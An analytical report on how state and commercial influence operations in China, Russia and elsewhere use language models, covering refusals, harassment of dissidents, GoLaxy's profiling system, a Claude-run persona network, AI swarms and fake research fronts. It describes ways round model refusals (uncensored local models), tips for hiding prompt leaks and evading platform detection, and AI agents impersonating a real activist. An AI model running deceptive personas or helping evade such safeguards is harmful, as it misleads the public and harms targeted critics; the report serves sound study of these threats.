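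Refusals can still make an operator's work harder. If each attempt were independent, an operator who tried a model with 9% compliance ten times would have a 61% chance of succeeding at least once. But a model is likely to refuse the same claims repeatedly, and each attempt gives the company another chance to notice the account. Recorded Future also argues that CopyCop's uncensored models had a drawback, because removing refusals can make a model worse at following instructions. Some articles contained a message from the model that the text it had been given was unclear, and mentioned the data format the operators had requested.

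Operators probably no longer have to choose between an obedient model and a competent one. The models CopyCop is suspected of using are small, date from 2024, and had to be modified to stop them refusing requests. In July 2026, an operator could download several newer models that complied with at least two-thirds of the propaganda requests without modification.

Investigators also get no disruption reports about a model that CopyCop runs itself, so they have only hacked files, server records and prompt leaks. Prompt leaks are easy to remove because many of the leaked notes begin with "Please note", which an operator could find with a text search before publishing.

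## China's police-linked operations abroad and their use of ChatGPT

People linked to China's police run language models on their own machines, as CopyCop's operators do, but one of them used ChatGPT for paperwork. In February 2026 OpenAI described what this user had typed, including a plan for one campaign and progress reports on many others. The user called the work "cyber special operations", a term that covered both covert propaganda and harassment of the Communist Party's critics, inside China and abroad.

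### Spamouflage

Spamouflage, the pro-Chinese network behind the retweeting cartoon cats, is the best-known of China's operations abroad. In August 2023, Meta attributed it to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. The same year, the US Department of Justice accused Chinese police officers of running a campaign to silence and threaten dissidents abroad. It alleged that the officers harassed critics from fake accounts, hacked into livestreams and published one dissident's personal details.

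Spamouflage also attacked companies. In 2022 its accounts disparaged Lynas Rare Earths, an Australian firm that planned a processing plant in Texas, and later attacked a Canadian and an American producer that had announced new capacity. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute and Mandiant, a cybersecurity firm, both concluded that the aim was to hurt companies that challenged China's dominance in rare earths. Chinese operators were already attacking named people and firms abroad before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

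### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025 the police-linked user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's first female prime minister that month. She had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. The plan had six parts:

1. post and amplify negative comments about her;
2. send Japanese politicians complaints about her stance on immigration, from email accounts posing as foreign residents;
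3. stir up anger over the cost of living, using fake accounts and local internet users;
4. accuse her of far-right leanings;
5. stir up anger about US tariffs, to distract from Japan's relations with China;
6. spread positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

ChatGPT refused to help, and the user stopped. At the end of October the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the same campaign. The report covered the first five parts, did not mention Inner Mongolia, and said that the operation had asked Japanese influencers for support. The operators had probably used Chinese models on their own machines instead of ChatGPT, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

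The status report included a hashtag that translates as "right-wing symbiont", which let investigators search for the campaign online. They found posts from late October onward on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists. The hashtag accompanied memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right connections and American beef flooding the Japanese market. In November, after she suggested that Japan could respond militarily to an attack on Taiwan, the accounts added criticism of her in English. None of this material seemed to come from OpenAI's models.

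The campaign reached almost nobody. The tweets and Pixiv posts typically drew no reaction, and the most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108 views. One YouTube channel posted the same video of Takaichi three times, first with an English title, then with the original hashtag, and finally with a new hashtag that had the same meaning in more natural Japanese. A better language model might have prevented the clumsy original hashtag, but even with the corrected one, the video had no more than four views by 28 November, and neither did the two earlier versions.

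These figures cover only the posts that remained online. The user said platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days, and some of the deleted posts may have done better. But accounts that last only a few days have little time to gain followers, so the deleted posts are unlikely to have reached a large audience. Takaichi won the election in a landslide in early 2026, though a campaign this small could hardly have changed the result.

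ChatGPT's refusal delayed the campaign by two weeks at most. The platforms probably did more damage by removing accounts, which the operators then had to replace. OpenAI learned what happened next only because the user trusted ChatGPT with the status report. If ChatGPT had also discouraged the user from sharing reports, OpenAI would have known that the campaign was planned but not that it went ahead.

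### Three hundred operators and 50,000 posts

According to one of the reports, 300 operators in the user's province worked on influence operations across Chinese and foreign platforms. Others mentioned equivalent teams in other provinces, but the user gave no sizes for them. OpenAI concludes only that there are at least hundreds of operators. If each of mainland China's 31 provincial-level regions had a team of 300, the total would be about 9,300 people.

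According to the user, these teams worked on more than 300 foreign platforms as well as Chinese ones such as Weibo and WeChat. They had made millions of posts on the Chinese networks and tens of thousands on the foreign ones, from thousands of accounts. They used AI for monitoring, profiling targets, translation, writing and internal documents. According to one monthly report, teams in the province had experimented with two Chinese open-weight language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and with YOLOv8, a program that recognises objects in images.

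OpenAI could not confirm that the teams used these models. The claim is believable because OpenAI had already found signs of the same practice. In early 2025 its investigators found a Chinese surveillance tool that they believed ran on Meta's Llama, according to a news report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Users who seemed to have links to Chinese government bodies also asked ChatGPT for help with proposals for monitoring systems. One proposed system, which OpenAI described in October 2025, would have compared transport bookings with police records to warn of travel by Uyghurs whom the authorities considered high-risk. OpenAI judged that these people were using ChatGPT as individuals and that their institutions had not adopted it. The police-linked user may likewise have been one employee who preferred ChatGPT for office work.

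The user reported that the unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and that under 150 of them, less than 0.3%, had received more than 300 shares or comments. This may overstate the interest from real people, because Chinese operations often comment on and share their own posts. The unit had little reason to invent such a poor result, though the user may have considered the 150 posts successes.

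Writing seems to have taken up little of the staff's time. If the whole provincial team of 300 made the 50,000 posts, each person made about 170. An employee of Russia's Internet Research Agency with a target of 50 tweets a day would have needed less than four days to write that many. The comparison is rough, because the unit may have been smaller than the provincial team and many operators worked on Chinese platforms. But a faster way to write the posts would not free many of those 300 people. More of the work seems to have gone into watching targets, keeping accounts alive and harassing people.

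### Harassment

The campaign against Takaichi needed to reach an audience and failed to. Harassment, by contrast, is meant to make a critic stop speaking out, so only the victim needs to see the messages. Some messages don't even need a human reader. For example, a false complaint to a social media company succeeds if the company's automated system restricts the critic's account.

The user's reports mentioned over 100 tactics for finding, pressuring and silencing critics. According to Axios, lead investigator Ben Nimmo told reporters that the effort was "industrialized". OpenAI looked for public traces of several of the campaigns the user described.

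| What the user claimed | What investigators found |
|---|---|
| Operators spread a false story that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, with a fake obituary and photos of a gravestone | Voice of America's Chinese service had reported mass-produced fake obituaries in August 2023. An X account calling itself his "Funeral Committee" posted one on 24 August |
| Operators provoked Hui Bo, a critic on X, into arguing, then filed thousands of reports against his replies, and X restricted his account | X had restricted the account by 29 November 2025, but nobody outside X can tell why |
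| They created dozens of copies of Hui Bo's account so that people searching for him would find the fakes | Copies filled the top results of a search for his name on X |
| They registered accounts in dissidents' names on Bluesky, to get there before the dissidents did | Five accounts impersonating Hui Bo had all appeared on 5 December 2024, and there were smaller batches for two other critics |
| They published personal information about more than 20 dissidents on a website they called a "pro-Japan exhibition hall" | That phrase was the logo of a site that OpenAI had linked to Spamouflage in May 2024 |
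| They used over 50 accounts against a pro-Taiwan account on X, and sent its owner terrorist images by private message | Private messages leave no public trace. The account was still active on 30 November 2025 |

There is good evidence that operators did most of these things, because the names, dates and phrases match, and some are too unusual to match by chance. One X account links the two kinds of work. In January 2025 it insulted Li Ying, a dissident known as "Teacher Li", and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders in nine replies to one of Li's tweets. It then posted nothing until November, when it began posting the hashtag against Takaichi.

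The evidence about the operations' effects is much weaker. The user reported that dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up entirely, and that platforms had taken down accounts. OpenAI warns against taking these claims lightly. Yet when it checked three of the named targets, Li, Hui Bo and the pro-Taiwan account, all three were still active at the end of November 2025. The check is biased towards critics who still post, because those who have gone quiet may have left nothing to find. An account can also remain active but reach far fewer people because of restrictions.

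The same effort included offline threats. In one case, the user said, plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, then photographed the posters and circulated the pictures as if the posters were genuine. Other reports described officers making false accusations to a suspect's employer or landlord, and the arrest of a young woman in China suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet. The user also described operators who posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident, apparently living in the United States, that their public statements had broken the law. Investigators could not check these accounts online. The accounts fit the pattern of the US charges from 2023, but a police employee writing for superiors would have had reason to exaggerate.

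If the claims are even partly true, the campaigns that reached the fewest people did the most harm. A threat against someone's parents can work without any views on social media, so the low engagement figures don't show that these campaigns did little harm.

Language models played a small part in the harassment that OpenAI could document. Operators spread the false story of Jie's death in August 2023, and OpenAI does not say that they used AI to do it. False obituaries and complaints to X are short, so people can easily write them without a model. Models could matter more when operators need thousands of complaints that seem to come from different people, or evidence to support them. The user described attaching AI-generated "screenshots" to some false reports. In this one area, volume alone could be effective, because a company that has to assess each complaint spends time on it whether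 or not it believes it.

### Other Chinese operations that used ChatGPT

The police-linked user was one person, but between February 2025 and June 2026 OpenAI also banned several groups that it thought came from China. Most of them used ChatGPT to write the propaganda itself. The table lists the six public campaigns for which OpenAI's ratings are known.

| Operation | When reported | What the operators used ChatGPT for | Breakout Scale |
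|---|---|---|---|
| Sneer Review | June 2025 | Comments in English, Chinese and Urdu, including replies to the operators' own posts; a performance review | Low Category Three, if the engagement was real |
| VAGue Focus | June 2025 | Posts and biographies for fake journalists; translating messages that sought information from targets | Low Category Two |
| Uncle Spam | June 2025 | Comments on both sides of the US tariff debate; logos for personas; code to collect data on users | Category Two |
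| Nine—emdash Line | October 2025 | Posts about Vietnam, the Philippine president and Hong Kong activists; advice on starting a TikTok trend | Category Two |
| Data Center Bandwagon | June 2026 | Comments and comic strips about electricity prices; login code; work reports | Category Two |
| Tech and Tariffs | June 2026 | Comments and cartoons about US trade policy; work reports; a concept for a monitoring system | Category One |

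The links to the Chinese state vary in strength. A Sneer Review user claimed to work for the Propaganda Department, but OpenAI could not verify this. Nine—emdash Line's accounts resembled Spamouflage's, but OpenAI found no technical connection. The Tech and Tariffs users asked about protests, petitioners and police incidents using the terms of China's public security system, and one called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for groups of accounts that flood a discussion. OpenAI could not say which institution these users belonged to.

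Sneer Review has the highest rating, but it produced much of its engagement itself. The operators posted a TikTok video smearing Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist who has criticised Chinese investment in her region, and used ChatGPT to write 220 comments for it. TikTok showed 199 comments on the video. The operation's two TikTok videos received 25,000 likes in total, and its main account's tweets typically got about 10,000 views each. OpenAI warned that some of this engagement was also fake, and said it would lower the rating if most of it was.

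The same operators used ChatGPT to generate dozens of comments attacking a Taiwanese game in which players resist the Communist Party, and then an article reporting that the game had met a widespread backlash. Nine—emdash Line did something similar on a smaller scale, posting an attack on Hong Kong activists from one account and a defence of them from another. Often the only replies to its posts came from its own accounts.

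Language models make it easy to invent commenters who each use different words, but they do not attract anyone outside the operation. Uncle Spam's operators asked ChatGPT for the best times to post, perhaps because they had learned what to fix from Meta's 2022 report that the same group posted during the Chinese working day. Most of their posts on X still received few or no likes.

The scale is a poor fit for VAGue Focus. The operation had nine known X accounts, and its operators described its fake news outlet as a cover for collecting intelligence. They translated offers of $2,000 an hour for interviews about US economic policy. As with harassment, success would have depended more on how particular people responded than on how many people saw the posts, but OpenAI rated only the public posts.

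Only one Chinese operation reached established outlets in this period. OpenAI's *Operation "Sponsored Discontent"* (2025) describes accounts that generated short comments in English and long news articles in Spanish, which Latin American news sites then published. Some sites linked the articles' author to a Chinese company, Jilin Yousen Culture Communication. According to Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025), the articles criticised the United States, and some ran as sponsored content. The comments attacked Cai Xia, a former professor at the Communist Party's main training school who became a critic. Nimmo said it was the first Chinese operation known to have translated long articles into Spanish and placed them in Latin America. ChatGPT made the Spanish text easy to produce, but the operators presumably paid to reach readers on sites that ran the articles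 as sponsored content.

### Data centres, tariffs and OpenAI itself

The two operations from June 2026 concerned AI, and OpenAI was both an investigator and a target. The Data Center Bandwagon accounts told Americans that AI data centres were raising their electricity bills. The operators asked ChatGPT for comic strips about rising prices at a power grid operator's auctions, based on a real regional newspaper's coverage, and posted them on X next to links to genuine news stories. Much of what they posted was therefore a slanted version of an argument that many Americans were already making.

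They also targeted Chinese people overseas. When they asked for insults against Teacher Li, ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory attacks. They also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States (students, mothers, clerks) and wrote to a YouTuber who had been a police officer in China, urging him to expose America's "dark side". OpenAI thought the tactic was new. If it had worked, the operators would have reached an audience that already trusted him, which matters more than the quality of their own posts. One of their work reports also discussed buying Facebook advertisements and keeping backup accounts in case the company removed the first ones.

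The Tech and Tariffs users wanted cartoons that showed Donald Trump and left out Xi Jinping. They asked for short, colloquial comments in bulk, in languages that included Italian and Japanese. A related set of X accounts falsely claimed that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data. OpenAI compares this with Spamouflage's attacks on rare-earth firms, since Beijing's five-year plans had named both AI and rare earths as priorities. The comparison is reasonable, but it rests on a few accounts that promoted one another, and OpenAI has an interest in presenting criticism of itself as a national security issue.

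OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) rates the tech and tariffs operation Category One. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: ‘Likely’ Chinese influence operation tried to use ChatGPT* gives the two operations' ratings as 1 and 2, so the data centre campaign was Category Two. It also reports that OpenAI has sought hundreds of millions of dollars to build data centres in the United States. OpenAI's main finding runs against that interest, though, because the company concluded that the campaign had not created the opposition to data centres or visibly increased it.

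Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) describes investors who went much further, claiming without good evidence that China was paying American activists to oppose data centres. Kevin O'Leary, a television personality behind a giant data centre in Utah, accused a local nonprofit of taking millions from the Chinese Communist Party. Its tax records showed revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade. Darren Linvill, who had studied the Internet Research Agency and DC Weekly, said his team had found little Chinese activity on the subject. In his view, China cares far more about what Americans think of China than about what they think of their neighbours. A Gallup poll had found that 71% of Americans opposed data centres in their own communities, so a foreign campaign could have added little opposition.

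A week before OpenAI published its findings, the chairman of the House energy committee asked the FBI and the White House's technology advisers for a briefing on Chinese influence in the debate. On the day of publication, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP said that Americans had legitimate questions about data centres and that the Chinese Communist Party was trying to divide them (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar: China Exploits America's Open Society in AI Debates*, 2026). The posts had become part of a national argument even though almost no ordinary users had read them. This may hurt real opponents of data centres if developers can now cite a genuine Chinese operation when they dismiss local objections.

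### Old habits and new targets

Much of this resembles the work of China's commentators at home, who flooded discussions with cheerful posts and emailed copies to their superiors for credit. The police-linked user's list of tactics included filling conversations critical of the party with pro-party or irrelevant content. Reports to superiors are even more prominent. The user wanted status reports polished, Sneer Review's operators wrote a performance review that began with logging into each account, and both of the June 2026 groups had ChatGPT edit work reports. The prediction that staff would use language models to fill quotas and describe the results well has held up.

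OpenAI's evidence may exaggerate how much of the work is reporting to superiors. Operators could write propaganda with a model on their own machines and use ChatGPT only for documents their bosses will read, and OpenAI would then see only those documents. The reports are also better evidence about what managers reward than about how staff spend their day.

The range of languages, from Urdu to Spanish, supports Ohlberg's expectation that models would matter more abroad than at home. Models probably save more work per post here than they did for commentators writing in Chinese. No case shows that an agency cut staff as a result.

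The attacks on opponents are the clearest departure from earlier behaviour. The leaked Zhanggong posts contained almost no taunting or argument, while these operators insult critics by name, provoke them into quarrels and spread sexual smears. The only cheerful part of the Takaichi plan, praise for life in Inner Mongolia, is the part missing from the status report.

The police and the propaganda offices have different jobs, which probably explains the difference. King and colleagues suspected that the police fabricated other kinds of posts, which the district archive would not have contained. Language models did not cause the difference, since the harassment of dissidents and the attacks on rare-earth firms began before the operators' known use of ChatGPT.

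Chinese officials can have a post they consider dangerous deleted at home, but they cannot order X to delete anything. They can instead try to get it removed through mass false reporting or by frightening whoever posted it. On this reading, the goal is much the same at home and abroad. Teacher Li became famous in 2022 by relaying videos of protests in China, the kind of material that King and colleagues found Chinese censors most eager to remove.

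This explanation does not cover Uncle Spam, which argued with Americans about tariffs from both sides. That has nothing to do with stopping protests in China and looks more like the Internet Research Agency's work. Obtaining the posts that the same police units make on Weibo and WeChat, where censors can help them, would allow a better test. If those posts also attack critics, the division of labour between police and propagandists explains the difference better than the inability to censor foreign platforms does.

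## Contractors that sell influence: GoLaxy, Rybar and a persona network run with Claude

China's police-linked operators seem to have been the state's own staff, but governments and parties can also buy influence work. Three sellers became publicly known in 2025 and 2026: GoLaxy, a Beijing technology company; an operator who ran fake accounts with Anthropic's Claude; and Rybar, the Russian media network. Some of the evidence comes from what they wrote for customers, and contractors have good reason to exaggerate, as the Social Design Agency did.

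### GoLaxy's internal documents

In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official at Vanderbilt University, a link to 399 pages of GoLaxy's internal documents, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. (Brett Goldstein is not the Goldstein of the 2023 forecast.) A disgruntled employee seems to have leaked them, The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reports. Goldstein and his colleague Brett Benson described the documents that August in a New York Times essay, reprinted by The Salt Lake Tribune as *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025), and later put them online as *The GoLaxy Documents*.

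In the documents, GoLaxy promotes a product called the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro. As the company and the two researchers describe it, the system would:

1. collect posts and user data in bulk, including 1.8 million WeChat articles a day, four million posts from X and 10,000 from Facebook;
2. build a profile of each target's values, beliefs, emotional tendencies and vulnerabilities;
3. watch for shifts in public opinion and for arguments by influential people;
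4. generate replies that suit the target's tone and interests;
5. post them through personas that also like and comment, and that adjust to how the target responds.

This targeting would be far more precise than the Internet Research Agency's, which aimed a few types of account at broad political groups. GoLaxy wrote that the system had already produced "certain political effects".

There is much less evidence of actual use. By its own account, in 2020 GoLaxy identified thousands of activists and opinion leaders among 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter accounts, then used fake profiles to "correct" critics of a new national security law. During China's Covid lockdowns, it used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of the government's pandemic policy, which the government later abandoned under public pressure. In December 2023, shortly before Taiwan's presidential election, it recommended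 messages that would exploit divisions among Taiwanese voters. The New York Times could not tell from the documents whether GoLaxy had used GoPro to generate and distribute propaganda automatically.

Most of the documents are undated, and most of the rest are from 2020, 2022 and 2023. The Hong Kong work came two years before ChatGPT. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* describes personas built with DeepSeek's reasoning model and reports that GoLaxy allegedly used them before the Taiwanese election of January 2024. GoLaxy may well have used fake accounts in Taiwan before the election, but it could not have used that model, which DeepSeek released a year later.

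In their essay, Goldstein and Benson called AI-driven propaganda "operational" but acknowledged that the documents contain no examples of the personas' conversations, the most novel part of the system.

GoLaxy also claimed to hold profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress and over 2,000 other prominent Americans. The documents do not show how detailed the profiles are, and a profile might be only a photo and a list of public statements. Former US officials told The New York Times that they had seen no evidence of GoLaxy running influence operations in the United States.

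The company's link to the Chinese state is better established than its use of the system. An institute of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy in 2010, and the institute's deputy director chairs the company. The documents describe work for the Ministry of State Security, China's main spy agency, and former US officials said American intelligence had confirmed this. GoLaxy said it was an independent business working mainly with open data. It denied building a bot network or tools for profiling individuals, or doing any work on Hong Kong or Taiwan. After The New York Times asked for comment, the company removed references to its national security work from its website. The deletions make its claim of independence hard to believe, but they are not evidence that it ran the personas.

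Ohlberg reports that researchers traced fake accounts from GoLaxy's files and found them at an early stage, with no sign yet of sophisticated campaigns. According to the files, Western platforms had become good at spotting bulk automation, so GoLaxy gave each persona its own device, a stable internet address and a fixed time zone. The company struggled to create personas on Facebook and was short of money. These admissions are more believable than its boasts, because a seller has no reason to invent them. They also suggest a limit to what language models can save. A model can write a thousand posts for little more than the price of one, but each persona still needs its own device or a convincing imitation of one.

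### The persona network run with Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (April 2025) describes a commercial operator that ran over 100 accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Each account had a persona with a fixed political alignment. Claude decided whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a post, depending on what the client wanted. It also wrote the comments and the prompts for image generators, and evaluated the resulting pictures.

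Claude was therefore helping to manage the accounts as well as writing for them. In a traditional operation, someone has to read the feed, choose which posts to answer and remember who each persona is supposed to be. If 100 personas each considered 50 posts a day, and a person needed 20 seconds to decide on each post, the decisions alone would take about 28 hours of work a day, or three to four full-time staff. The labour saved is modest at this size but would grow with the number of accounts.

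The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real users, but none of their content went viral. Anthropic thinks the operator cared more about long-term engagement and moderate messages than wide exposure. "Engaged with" is a weak measure, since it could mean only that a persona liked someone's post. Anthropic did not report how many people replied to the personas or followed them back, which would be better evidence of relationships. It said the narratives were consistent with state-affiliated campaigns but did not confirm a link to any state.

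Anthropic has since found larger businesses of this kind. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes LKM Company, a French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake local news sites and published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The company's system rewrote the same news story with opposite political slants for different audiences. On 11 September 2025, several of the sites published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Anthropic found no evidence that a government directed the work.

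BBS Bilisim, a technology company in Istanbul, sold a "military-grade" political platform aimed at Malaysia. The platform had about 1,000 fake X accounts and used census and electoral data to target voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Customers could choose how many artificial views a post got, and one request was for a million views on the prime minister's account. The company's dashboard reported millions of views for another official, but Anthropic could not verify those figures, and the company could have faked them.

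Anthropic rated both companies' operations Category Two on the Breakout Scale, because their material had not spread beyond their own accounts and sites. The ratings may understate what the firms could have done later, since Anthropic says it often catches operations before they have time to build an audience.

### Rybar's proposals and six tweets

Rybar already had a large audience when people linked to it turned to ChatGPT. Its main Russian-language Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a user linked to Rybar had asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services for unnamed clients. The services included running X and Telegram accounts and a bilingual "investigative journalism" site about Africa, placing paid articles in French-language media, and using a network of accounts to amplify the material.

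The same user had ChatGPT edit a proposal for what seemed to be an election interference team in Africa that would recruit local agents and organise large events. Other prompts concerned a campaign in the Democratic Republic of Congo, elections in Burundi and Cameroon, and options for Madagascar that included inflaming protests. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year, about what the Internet Research Agency's parent project spent in two weeks in 2016.

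OpenAI found no activity on the ground in Africa that matched the proposals and did not identify any buyer, so the $600,000 is only a proposed figure. The proposal also relied on people and events, which suggests that Rybar did not expect to win elections with posts alone.

Accounts on X and Telegram with no declared connection to Rybar posted comments that the operation's users had generated in batches with ChatGPT. On Telegram, two channels quoted posts from two others, but all four posts came from the same batch, so the apparent discussion had a single author. OpenAI could not tell how the comments got from ChatGPT to these accounts. Rybar might control the accounts, sell to them or simply share material with them. OpenAI rated the operation at the top end of Category Three because it was spread widely across social media, though no mainstream news outlet had picked it up.

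The best evidence on what determined reach comes from six tweets that OpenAI traced to a single prompt. Their views ranged from 57 to over 150,000, and the account behind the most-viewed tweet had about 725 times as many followers as the account behind the least-viewed. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the text.

Follower counts do not explain the whole gap. The larger account got about one view for every four followers, and the smaller one about one for every 15. If views had risen in proportion to followers, the smaller account's tweet would have had about 200 views instead of 57. The difference could come from the wording, the time of posting, a retweet by someone popular, X's ranking system, or followers that the smaller account had bought.

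The comparison has other limits:

- The tweets came from one prompt but were not identical, and nobody assigned them to accounts at random. An operator might give the best tweet to the biggest account.
- All six were AI-generated, so they cannot show whether a person's tweet would have done better or worse from the same account.
- An account may have gained its followers by posting things people liked, so good writing could matter over several years even if it hardly affects a single tweet.

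An experiment could separate these factors by posting human and AI tweets from the same accounts in random order. OpenAI's evidence is still enough to reject the idea that AI text attracts an audience by itself, because differences in quality among six tweets could hardly explain a 2,600-fold gap.

### The argument that swarms would be different

All three sellers kept people in charge. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) argues that a new kind of operation is coming, in which groups of AI agents would coordinate with little human help. According to the paper, such a "swarm" could overcome the limits of earlier campaigns. Its agents could map social networks, find receptive communities and tailor their appeals to win followers in each one. Platforms look for accounts that behave too much alike, so the agents could avoid detection by writing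 and posting differently from one another. They could also test many versions of a message, keep the most successful, and stay in a community for years at little cost.

Schroeder and colleagues stress the harm of false consensus most. People partly judge what is true or acceptable by what others seem to think. The average of many people's guesses can be more accurate than an expert's, but only if the guesses are independent. A thousand personas run by one operator look like separate opinions but add no information. Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional on how platforms and governments respond.

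Schroeder and colleagues' main historical example is the Internet Research Agency, whose posts went mostly to 1% of users and had no detectable effect on opinions. They take this to illustrate the limits of human operators, who are expensive and slow to adapt. But the agency had plenty of tweets and too few readers, so their case depends on whether AI agents could win an audience that human operators could not.

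Volume alone is a poor way to reach people. An operator would need about 2,600 accounts like Rybar's smallest to match the views of its largest, even if no two accounts reached the same person. Automated testing also needs viewers. If 1% of viewers like one version of a post and 1.2% like another, telling the versions apart by the usual statistical standards takes about 43,000 views of each, or about 750 tweets per version from an account that gets 57 views a tweet. Larger differences take fewer views to detect, and agents could pool their results.

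Replying to popular posts is a better route, because a persona's comments can reach those posts' audiences. Twenty comments that agree could make an opinion seem common even if none of the accounts has any followers. This is the most plausible part of the argument, and it fits the Claude network, which interacted with other people's posts. However, Schroeder and colleagues themselves expect that platforms and users flooded with AI posts may rely more on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame, which would push unknown personas further down the page.

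### Does a swarm exist yet?

Anthropic's 2026 report describes a network linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group, whose members shared one AI agent. This network is closer to a swarm than any of the contractors. The table compares it and the 2025 Claude network with the five parts of Schroeder and colleagues' definition of a swarm.

| A swarm... | Claude persona network, 2025 | MEK-linked network, 2026 |
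|---|---|---|
| keeps persistent identities and memory | Yes, consistent personas | Yes, long-term memory files |
| pursues shared goals while varying tone and content | Yes, with a different set of narratives for each client | Yes, with content adjusted to different audiences |
| adapts in real time | It responded to individual posts, but there is no evidence that it learned from results | It held live conversations, but people updated its instructions |
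| needs little human oversight | Partly | No, a committee approved content |
| works across platforms | X and Facebook | Telegram, Instagram, X and others |

Neither network clearly meets all five conditions, and human oversight is the clearest gap. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests of its Claude Mythos Preview model, reports that the model needed substantial human direction for most steps of a campaign and could not manage networks of personas effectively without help. The fully trained model refused the tasks from the start. Anthropic has released stronger models since, so that result may already be out of date.

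*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper about Africa, argues that even as models improve, campaigns that combine people and AI are more likely than fully autonomous ones, because effective operations depend on networks embedded in local communities. Rybar's plan to recruit local agents supports this.

Simulations cannot supply the missing evidence. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an artificial social network in which 1,000 AI operators tried to influence 10,000 simulated citizens. Three of its seven authors had also worked on the swarms paper. In each of two experiments, the researchers compared 13 runs that included the operators with 13 matched runs that did not, and measured how far the citizens' attitudes moved on a scale from 0 to 10. In the first experiment, the operators raised trust in Russia and support for eating insects by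 0.13 points each. In the second, they lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34 points. All three results were statistically significant.

The way the program changes attitudes explains why these numbers say little about real people. Each time a citizen sees a post that the program measures, the citizen's attitude moves by

Δ = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ

where p is how persuasive a language model judges the post to be, τ is the citizen's trust in its source, u is a weight for that citizen, r shrinks as the same post is repeated, λ sets how fast the attitude can change, d is the direction in which the post pushes, and γ is the judge's confidence. Olejnik and colleagues set the rule and its parameters in advance. Operators write posts that push in the chosen direction, so a shift that way was close to built in, and its size depends heavily on the chosen values.

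One in eleven accounts also belonged to the operators. At that ratio, a campaign aimed at the 51 million Americans who used Twitter in 2016 would have needed about five million fake accounts. X's head of product has alleged that China controls 5 to 10 million accounts there, a figure that Ohlberg does not vouch for. Even if the figure is right, owning that many accounts is much easier than running each one as a convincing person.

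Olejnik and colleagues say that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion. They built the system so that researchers could trace a campaign from the first post to the measured change and test defences against it. It is useful for that, but it cannot show that anyone has run a swarm or that one would work. GoLaxy's documents have a similar limit, because they describe a system but do not show that it was used.

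The MEK-linked network did not need a large audience. Its operators had the agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold conversations with his contacts through a clone of his account. They also sent a fabricated news headline to more than 30 people. The activist's contacts apparently did not know they were talking to an AI-assisted account. They already trusted him, so the agent began with the trust that GoLaxy's invented personas would have had to earn.

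## Fake experts and think tanks that reach real news outlets

An operation can exploit the trust people place in a news outlet by getting it to run a story or an article, much as the MEK-linked agent exploited trust in a real activist. In 2026 OpenAI described four operations that posed as independent researchers, journalists or experts, and three of them got material into real outlets. Two of the four, Dark Clark, run from Russia, and Bogus Bylines, run from Iran, appeared in its October report on "false front" operations.

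### Dark Clark's research center

The Dark Clark operators wrote their prompts mostly in Russian and used VPNs to get around OpenAI's ban on access from Russia. They mostly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, though some of their work concerned domestic politics, especially in Argentina and Bolivia. Like China's police-linked operators, they used ChatGPT mainly for reports to a superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to write campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes some exceptions, including fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

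OpenAI named the operation after Mia Clark, the invented head of the Social Research Center, which described itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and on India's relations with the region. The operators' reports discussed pay scales, hiring and dismissals, so OpenAI thinks the operators ran the center rather than just observing it or working for it. They also used Clark's name to hire researchers, pay their salaries and direct their work, according to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026).

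The researchers interviewed experts and wrote reports, apparently without knowing that they were working for Russians. The center published more than 60 articles, many of them original research. OpenAI called it the most complex front identity it had disrupted since it began reporting in 2024.

The Internet Research Agency had done much the same in 2020, and NPR reports that OpenAI made this comparison too. People linked to the agency set up PeaceData, a site that posed as an independent news outlet in English and Arabic. They used fake editors with computer-generated faces to hire real freelance journalists, who did not know who was paying them. After a tip from the FBI, Facebook removed 13 accounts and two pages that promoted the site. The pages had about 14,000 followers.

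In 2020 no language model could reliably write a publishable article, so PeaceData had to find human writers. Dark Clark's operators paid salaries even though ChatGPT could have drafted 60 articles about India and Latin America in a day or two for very little money. Presumably they wanted local employees who could do things a model cannot, such as interview a professor or meet a journalist. Real staff also make a front harder to expose, because anyone who checks on them will find people with real careers.

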